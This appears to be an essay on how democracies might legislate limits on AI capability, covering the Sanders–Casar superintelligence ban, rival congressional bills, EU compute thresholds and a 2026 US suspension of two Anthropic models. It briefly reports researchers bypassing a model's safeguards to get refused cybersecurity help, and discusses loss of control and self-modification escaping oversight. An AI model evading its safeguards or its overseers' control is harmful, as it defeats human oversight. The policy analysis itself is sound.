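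The bill's new department would presumably rule first on whether a system qualifies. Prosecutors could then bring charges, and judges would make the final decision. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to tell people what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to guess how risky an imagined typical case of each crime would be. The bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would require a similar guess about a system that does not exist yet. The Court did not object in general to laws that apply a standard of risk to what somebody actually did. A rule tied to a system's measured score on a named test would therefore be much safer in court, though it would raise the question of who writes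 the test.

A definition of superintelligence covers fewer systems if it joins its conditions with "and" rather than "or". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises an earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill describes superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system must meet all three conditions, so a highly capable model that only answers questions would fall outside the definition. Sanders and Casar join their conditions with "or", so a system needs to meet only one.

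### The trigger

The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill uses a compute threshold, which developers can check before training starts. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act.

A model with 70 billion parameters would reach that threshold after

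10^25 ÷ (6 × 7×10^10) ≈ 2.4×10^13 tokens,

or about 24 trillion, and such a model is small beside the largest ones. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10^25 operations. The pause would thus stop companies from training a new model with half the computing that went into a leading model of three years earlier. Sanders and Casar may reasonably prefer a net that is too wide to one with holes, particularly for a temporary measure. Still, a threshold this low catches many systems that nobody thinks superintelligent, and leaves the department to sort them out afterwards.

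Legislators can also choose a trigger unrelated to the model, such as the company's revenue. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, placed its main duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Revenue can be measured more reliably than intelligence. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet would be exempt from those duties, however large its training runs.

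### Ban, pause and licence

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

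Congress itself would decide on the ban and the pause. For the charters, it would decide only that companies need permission, and the department would set the requirements for getting it. Requiring permission still matters, because it determines what happens when officials are slow or unsure. A company that needs a licence must wait for their answer, but if officials only have a power to intervene, it can go ahead until they stop it.

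The condition for ending the pause gives a lot of power to people who might not share the sponsors' aims. The president nominates a cabinet secretary, the Senate confirms the nominee and Congress supplies the money, so any of them could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue rules that require little. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Unless the statute sets minimum requirements for the rules, the department could technically meet the condition and leave development as free as before.

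Congress could keep the decision to lift a limit for itself. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI, so elected members would have to vote to lift the limit. However, a gridlocked Congress could leave a temporary halt in place for many years, whether or not the danger had passed.

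A later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban through ordinary legislation, because no Congress can bind its successors. But repeal has to clear the same obstacles as enactment, so a limit that is hard to pass is also hard to remove. Some drafters use an expiry date to force a new vote. The Obernolte–Trahan draft did this for its override of state laws, which would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. If a capability limit had an expiry date, though, opponents could end it just by blocking renewal.

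Hawley and Blumenthal propose that Congress start with testing and choose a permanent system later. Under their text, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, officials must deliver a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days. They must also present options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Elected members would keep the final decision and have better information when they make it, but they would wait about a year in a fast-moving field.

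### Enforcement and penalties

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of scientists would advise the department. A cabinet department is clearly accountable to an elected president, but a president who wants faster development can appoint a secretary who agrees.

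The sponsors propose punishing violations with what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so prison adds a deterrent that executives cannot pass on to shareholders or insure against.

The criminal penalties also cover recklessness, a provision that Reason criticizes. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The provision would prevent a developer from training a forbidden system and going free by truthfully saying that nobody had intended it. But it could also send researchers to prison over a risk that experts dispute, under an unclear definition, so the recklessness provision and the definition are much harder to defend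 together than separately.

LegisLetter reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could treat the minimum fine as a cost of less than 1% of its revenue.

Sanders and Casar would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Congress can state such a policy and pay for the staff, but it cannot make an unwilling president negotiate. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

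### The rival bills

Other lawmakers have proposed weaker controls that are more likely to pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three texts that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. In October, Politico published a proposal that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

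| Text | Who may block a model | On what evidence | Can it limit the growth of capability? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government, through the Commerce Department | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | No general limit; the July version allowed suspension of a company's development | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator, by withholding approval | Evaluation before release | Indirectly, by refusing releases | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
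| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government, through the Commerce Department | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies | Yes, the government could require limits on its pace | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Only by blocking particular models | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to redraft this |

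Small differences in these provisions could matter a lot. The July version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's draft required the government to prove such a risk to a court. Court review gives companies more protection against an arbitrary or vindictive official, which is a real concern when one government oversees a handful of rich firms. But it also takes time, and the government would have to prove the risk when the company holds most of the evidence.

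"Imminent" is an awkward standard for a capability limit in either version, because the purpose of such a limit is to act before a danger is close. A model that made the next model much harder to control might harm nobody for a year, and officials would struggle to call the danger imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

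The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial in this industry. The draft also leaves the government to choose the rate of growth.

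The drafters of these bills also leave to others the more basic judgement of how much danger to accept. The section-by-section summary of the June draft, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines. Members of Congress could set the acceptable risk as a number, such as no more than one chance in a million per year, but they would then have to defend that number to voters. Officials would also have no agreed way to measure whether a model met it.

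### Federal law and state law

A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress may also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not general laws or rules on how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

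Software companies' trade associations supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected to the override. Congress had already shown little support for overriding state laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By December 2026 none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

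There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. Californians are about 12% of Americans, but a California cap on training would govern several of the country's leading developers, and other Americans would have no vote on it. A company could also move its training to Nevada. California might still reach that company by banning the sale of models trained above a threshold, and few developers would want to lose the state's customers. The Supreme Court allowed a similar kind of ban in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

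The best compromise for a capability limit is probably a federal minimum standard that states may exceed. It would protect everyone in the country to some degree, and state legislatures could still act when Congress is stuck or has written the rule badly. Companies would have to duplicate some compliance work, but the dozen firms involved are large enough to afford lawyers in several states.

### From committee to signature

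Congress is not close to enacting any of these texts. A bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject, and AI falls under many. Saxena reports that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it was split into 11 bills. In the summer, the science committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," hoped for a hearing in November.

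After a majority vote in the House, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget bills can avoid this, but a ban on training an AI model would not qualify as one. Forty-one senators can therefore block a limit. The 21 least populous states have 42 senators and about 11% of the population. Those states don't vote as a bloc, but an elected body can still fall well short of representing people equally.

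If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

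On 3 November 2026 voters filled every seat in the House and about a third of those in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar had said that their ban should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook both chambers, but control of both chambers does not bring 60 votes in the Senate, let alone 67. Trump's term also runs until January 2029. The elections therefore could not by themselves remove the main obstacles to a ban. Casar's skinny bill, which he thinks could win some Republican support, looks like a response to these obstacles.

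### Money and the claim to speak for voters

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on these legislators' elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, and it opposes most strict regulation of AI. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

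These sums weaken the claim that legislators represent voters equally. An equal vote matters less if one industry can help choose the candidates, and a legislator who sees a colleague targeted may drop a bill without being asked. Hendrix cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law.

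The best-known evidence for the general complaint is a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They found that the views of economic elites and organised interests had a substantial independent effect on government policy, while those of average citizens had almost none. Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about 90% of those questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, which is an advantage but hardly control. Neither finding shows what happens on a technical subject that few voters follow, where industry influence is probably stronger than average.

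If the influence of industry money makes a legislature less legitimate, a decision by the industry alone must be even less legitimate. The companies also disagree with one another, and they have to win over legislators whom voters can remove. The more serious risk is that companies will shape details few people read, such as a definition or a burden of proof. Anthropic, for example, was free to propose a text, as any group is, but the public saw its draft only because somebody leaked it. The company then said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If companies published such drafts from the start, which would take little effort, critics could find the weak clauses sooner.

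### A parliamentary comparison

A legislature without a separately elected president faces fewer obstacles. In the United Kingdom, the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, and the unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year. Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in 2024, and a prime minister with that majority could probably have passed a capability limit within months. But Labour received about 34% of the vote, so the limit could have become law even though most voters had not supported the party behind it.

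Because the cabinet also controls the timetable, little passes without its support. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a campaign by the nonprofit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Des Browne, who compared the danger of superintelligence with that of nuclear war. The government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Members without ministerial backing can ask questions, hold debates and introduce their own bills, but those bills seldom become law.

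A British statute would also cover only part of the industry. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Parliament could forbid it to train a model above a threshold there, but its American owner could move the work abroad. Parliament could instead bar models above the threshold from the British market, which would give foreign developers some reason to comply. They would weigh the loss of about 70 million potential users against what they expected to gain from the larger model.

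## Handing the decision to agencies and executives

Even a British government with a large majority would need months to pass a capability limit, and Congress can need years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the time Congress can take to act. He grants that governments often have good reasons to move slowly, but he also thinks detailed rules written in advance tend to focus on the wrong things. In Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. A company can rewrite its policy when it notices this, but a legislature has to pass another law.

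### What can change in 18 months

METR tracks progress by the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, and

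18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, or a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend held, they would reach 864 hours, about five months of full-time work, by the time those measures applied. This projection doesn't include the time Congress would take to pass the bill.

The models would not be 32 times as capable. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for ability on which equal steps mean equal gains, like the scales we have for temperature. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, where a computer can check the answer and progress is unusually fast. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

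AI appears less capable when measured on work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of roughly three hours, not 27. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do on real work, and that the gap is widening. Still, OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even if it doubled only once every seven months, it would increase about sixfold in 18 months.

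So speed is a problem, though a smaller one than the factor of 32 suggests. It is a stronger argument against writing fixed numbers into a statute than against having Congress decide, because Congress can let someone else change the numbers.

### How voters keep a hold on an agency

A legislature delegates when it transfers part of its rule-making power to an agency or an executive. Amodei proposes something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Congress would name four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Independent testers would examine large models for these dangers, and the government could block a model that failed. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

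Voters control such an agency only indirectly. They elect the members of Congress who write its mandate and fund it, and the president who nominates its head. American agencies must usually publish a draft rule, invite comments, answer the serious ones and give reasons that a court can examine. Congress can hold hearings, cut the budget or repeal the mandate. These steps let people outside the agency influence it, but they take time, and an ordinary rule often takes more than a year. Delegation therefore saves less time than it seems to unless the legislature also shortens the procedure.

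### The European threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change a numerical threshold, but elected politicians can object.

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from the amount of computation, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this group, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of any model in the group must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and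 guard it against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to comply, and it can require them to withdraw a model.

The Commission is supposed to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it out of date. It does this through a "delegated act", which changes details of a law without passing a new one. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission sends the act to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national ministers sit. Each has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. Blocking it takes an absolute majority in Parliament (361 of 720 members) or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

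Three months is quick for a legislature and a little less than one doubling on METR's trend. The process is this fast because silence counts as consent, so a busy Parliament might let an important change through without much thought. The Commission can adjust the threshold to decide which models need extra scrutiny, but it can't turn the threshold into a cap that forbids the largest ones, because the EU's treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law to the legislature.

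The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how to count the operations, and in November it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. Neither step changed the 10^25 figure.

### What American courts allow

Congress could not copy the European right of objection. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let either house cancel an official's decision to allow a foreigner to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. Since 1996 the Congressional Review Act has let the Senate reject a new agency rule by simple majority, without the usual 60 votes to end debate. But the president can veto the rejection, and will usually want to keep a rule written by his or her own appointees. Congress can instead require both houses to approve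 a new threshold before it takes effect, so that the change fails if Congress does nothing.

Other doctrines limit what Congress can hand over. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet. The Court last struck down statutes for failing it in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it declined to make the test much stricter. The major questions doctrine is a greater threat to a capability limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance, and stopping the largest AI projects would surely be one. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court held that judges must decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency.

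If Congress told the commerce secretary to regulate AI "in the public interest" and the secretary capped training at 10^27 operations, a developer would have a good chance of overturning the cap. Suppose instead that Congress ordered a cap between 10^26 and 10^28, and told the secretary to lower it whenever tests showed that models under it could help an untrained person make a pathogen. Congress would plainly have authorised a cap, and the secretary would only choose its level. The second statute is also more democratic, since elected members would have voted on the most important question, whether to have a cap. Critics of the major questions doctrine reply that it lets unelected judges decide which questions are major, and that Congress can't clearly describe a danger nobody has yet imagined.

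### The summer of 2026

The Trump administration restricted frontier models in 2026 without a new AI statute. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

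The order could hardly have imposed a compulsory scheme lawfully, because it cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws in general but no particular statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. The article also notes that the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

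Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used compulsion after all. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality that fast, so it turned both models off for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out that Anthropic had given the government a preview before release.

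On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July, after 19 days, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. In return, it had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it gave to officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term ...". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wider launch.

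The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to the text.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two existing powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

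Neither fits the case well. A person who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends it questions and gets answers, while the model stays on a server. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that each answer might count as exported technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An essay for the Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

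A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual rules on public comment and from much ordinary judicial review, so such a plaintiff has few other arguments. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) also warns against assuming that the government would lose, because judges defer heavily to it on national security. That deference has limits, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs.

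Even if read broadly, these powers would not limit how capable AI becomes. They govern who may receive a technology, so a company could keep training larger models with American staff. Joe Biden came closest of any American president to regulating training itself, with a 2023 order that used a defence production law to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

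### Is an elected president enough?

There is a decent case for what the administration did. Congress wrote the 2018 Act in broad terms because it could not predict which technologies would become dangerous. Voters chose the president, who answers for the whole executive branch. When a specific danger appeared, officials acted within hours, and they withdrew the order in under three weeks. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless summarizes the argument for the suspension as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Lutnick later said that the government had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude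 Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The suspension passes part of the authorisation test because an official answerable to an elected president overruled a developer, which no advisory panel could do. But Congress never decided that the government should approve AI models before release, as a licensing authority would, and the president's own order had said that no such requirement was being created.

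It does much worse on accountability. In his letter, Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason for the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and no official published the evidence. Anthropic maintained that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Outsiders had no way to judge whether they were right, and other companies could not learn from the episode what would get their own models suspended.

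Voters can punish a president for misusing such a power, but only every four years and only if they find out. Trump can't run again, so they could punish only his party. Between elections, a president can use the power to favour friends. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence of that, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official with good evidence against Fable 5 would have had a strong reason to publish some of it, if only to show that the action against the model was not a second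 punishment.

### Secrecy and expertise

Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers, and developers find it harder to train their models to pass a test that is classified. But legislators can't supervise work that is hidden from them, and the obstacle they face depends on who is keeping the secret.

Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, though in practice the most sensitive items go only to a few committees or leaders. Most of their staff lack the clearance to help them understand it. A member who reads something alarming can't repeat it to voters or explain a vote that depended on it. The executive also chooses much of what members see.

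A company's own secrets are even harder to obtain. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's part in the research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave a senator who must vote on a limit on recursive self-improvement relying on METR's word. A committee could subpoena the redacted material if a majority of its members agreed.

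METR's access was still useful. In August Anthropic had said that its models had not reached a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the evidence showed that the company had already passed it. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. An independent evaluator with deep access can evidently find things a company's own report leaves out. A statute could require such access and have the evaluator give the full report to a committee and publish its conclusions, with a range of uncertainty.

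The government also needs people who can understand the report. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million. A regulator without enough experts tends to rely on the industry's. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency modelled on the FAA would therefore need enough money to check developers' claims itself.

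### Fast rules that stay accountable

A legislature can act quickly in the future by voting now on what will happen. The simplest way is a limit that tightens by formula. For example, Congress could set a cap of

10^26 × 2^(−t) operations,

where t is the number of years since enactment. The cap would fall to 2.5×10^25 after two years without another vote. This would offset improvements in training methods if they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year. But if methods improved faster the cap would in effect loosen, and if they improved more slowly it would tighten for no good reason.

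A trigger tied to evidence avoids that problem. IFP proposes an "if-then" form of pacing, in which the government specifies in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and at what level. If developers passed that level, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power from such research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. IFP would use incentives, but Congress could attach a binding halt to the same trigger. The Supreme Court has accepted laws of this kind since the nineteenth century, when it let Congress impose import duties that applied once the president found that a country was treating American goods unfairly. But a president who dislikes the halt might never declare that the condition has been met, so the statute should name the test, require officials to run it on a schedule and let a court order them to report the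 result.

Emergency orders need an expiry date more than statutes do, because a single official can issue them. The Atlantic Council article proposes that any order suspending a public model should require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which the government would send to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days, so the time limit would not have shortened it, but while the models were still off, committee members would have learned from the finding why the government had acted.

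An expiry date also avoids the problem *Chadha* created. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but Congress had to change this after the ruling. When both houses voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. If the emergency had lapsed automatically, Trump would have needed a majority in both houses to extend it.

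Elected members should still make some decisions, such as whether to lift a permanent cap, and they can bind themselves to decide promptly. A statute could guarantee a vote in both houses within 30 days of an agency's recommendation, with no amendments and no 60-vote threshold in the Senate. Congress has used a similar procedure to close military bases, where members agreed on the goal but each wanted to protect a base at home. Thirty days is short enough to keep up with AI, but members would have little time to master the evidence unless an evaluator had been reporting to them all along.

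The fullest recent plan is in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, thinks the usual American method of passing a vague law and leaving the rest to an independent agency no longer works. She notes that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. She would therefore write companies' main duties into the statute and make each developer prove that its model is safe. Technical and security experts would set the detailed standards by a deadline (six months in a framework by Senator Mark Kelly that she cites). If they missed the deadline, default rules would take effect automatically.

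Congress used such defaults in a 1984 law on hazardous waste, which banned companies from burying untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set standards for treating it. The agency had often missed earlier deadlines but largely met these, and industry had a reason to help because the ban would have been worse for it than the standards. An AI statute could similarly forbid training above a stated threshold until the standards exist. But weak standards would be enough to end the ban, as with the Sanders–Casar pause.

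Kornbluh also wants an expert agency with its own source of money, so that neither the industry's allies in Congress nor a hostile president could cut off its funding. Voters would lose some control over the agency, since the annual budget is one of the few ways their representatives can influence it. In exchange, she would let citizens sue to enforce the rules and let state attorneys general enforce federal requirements. But a citizen who sues in federal court must normally show a concrete injury, and someone worried about a model being trained in secret would struggle to show one before the model did any harm. Attorneys general are probably the better enforcers, because voters elect them in most states and they can demand documents from a company before they sue.

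## Letting the public decide: referendums, polls and citizens' assemblies

Citizens can help enforce limits set by others, by suing a developer or electing an attorney general to sue for them. They can also help set limits by answering polls, voting in referendums or serving on citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to study a question and then recommend or decide. Polls are not binding, referendums can bind a government, and the sponsor of an assembly decides how much force its conclusions have. In all three, whoever writes the question has considerable influence over the answer.

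### What polls show

Americans tell pollsters fairly consistently that AI is moving too fast. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults chose "too fast", 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A few days before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

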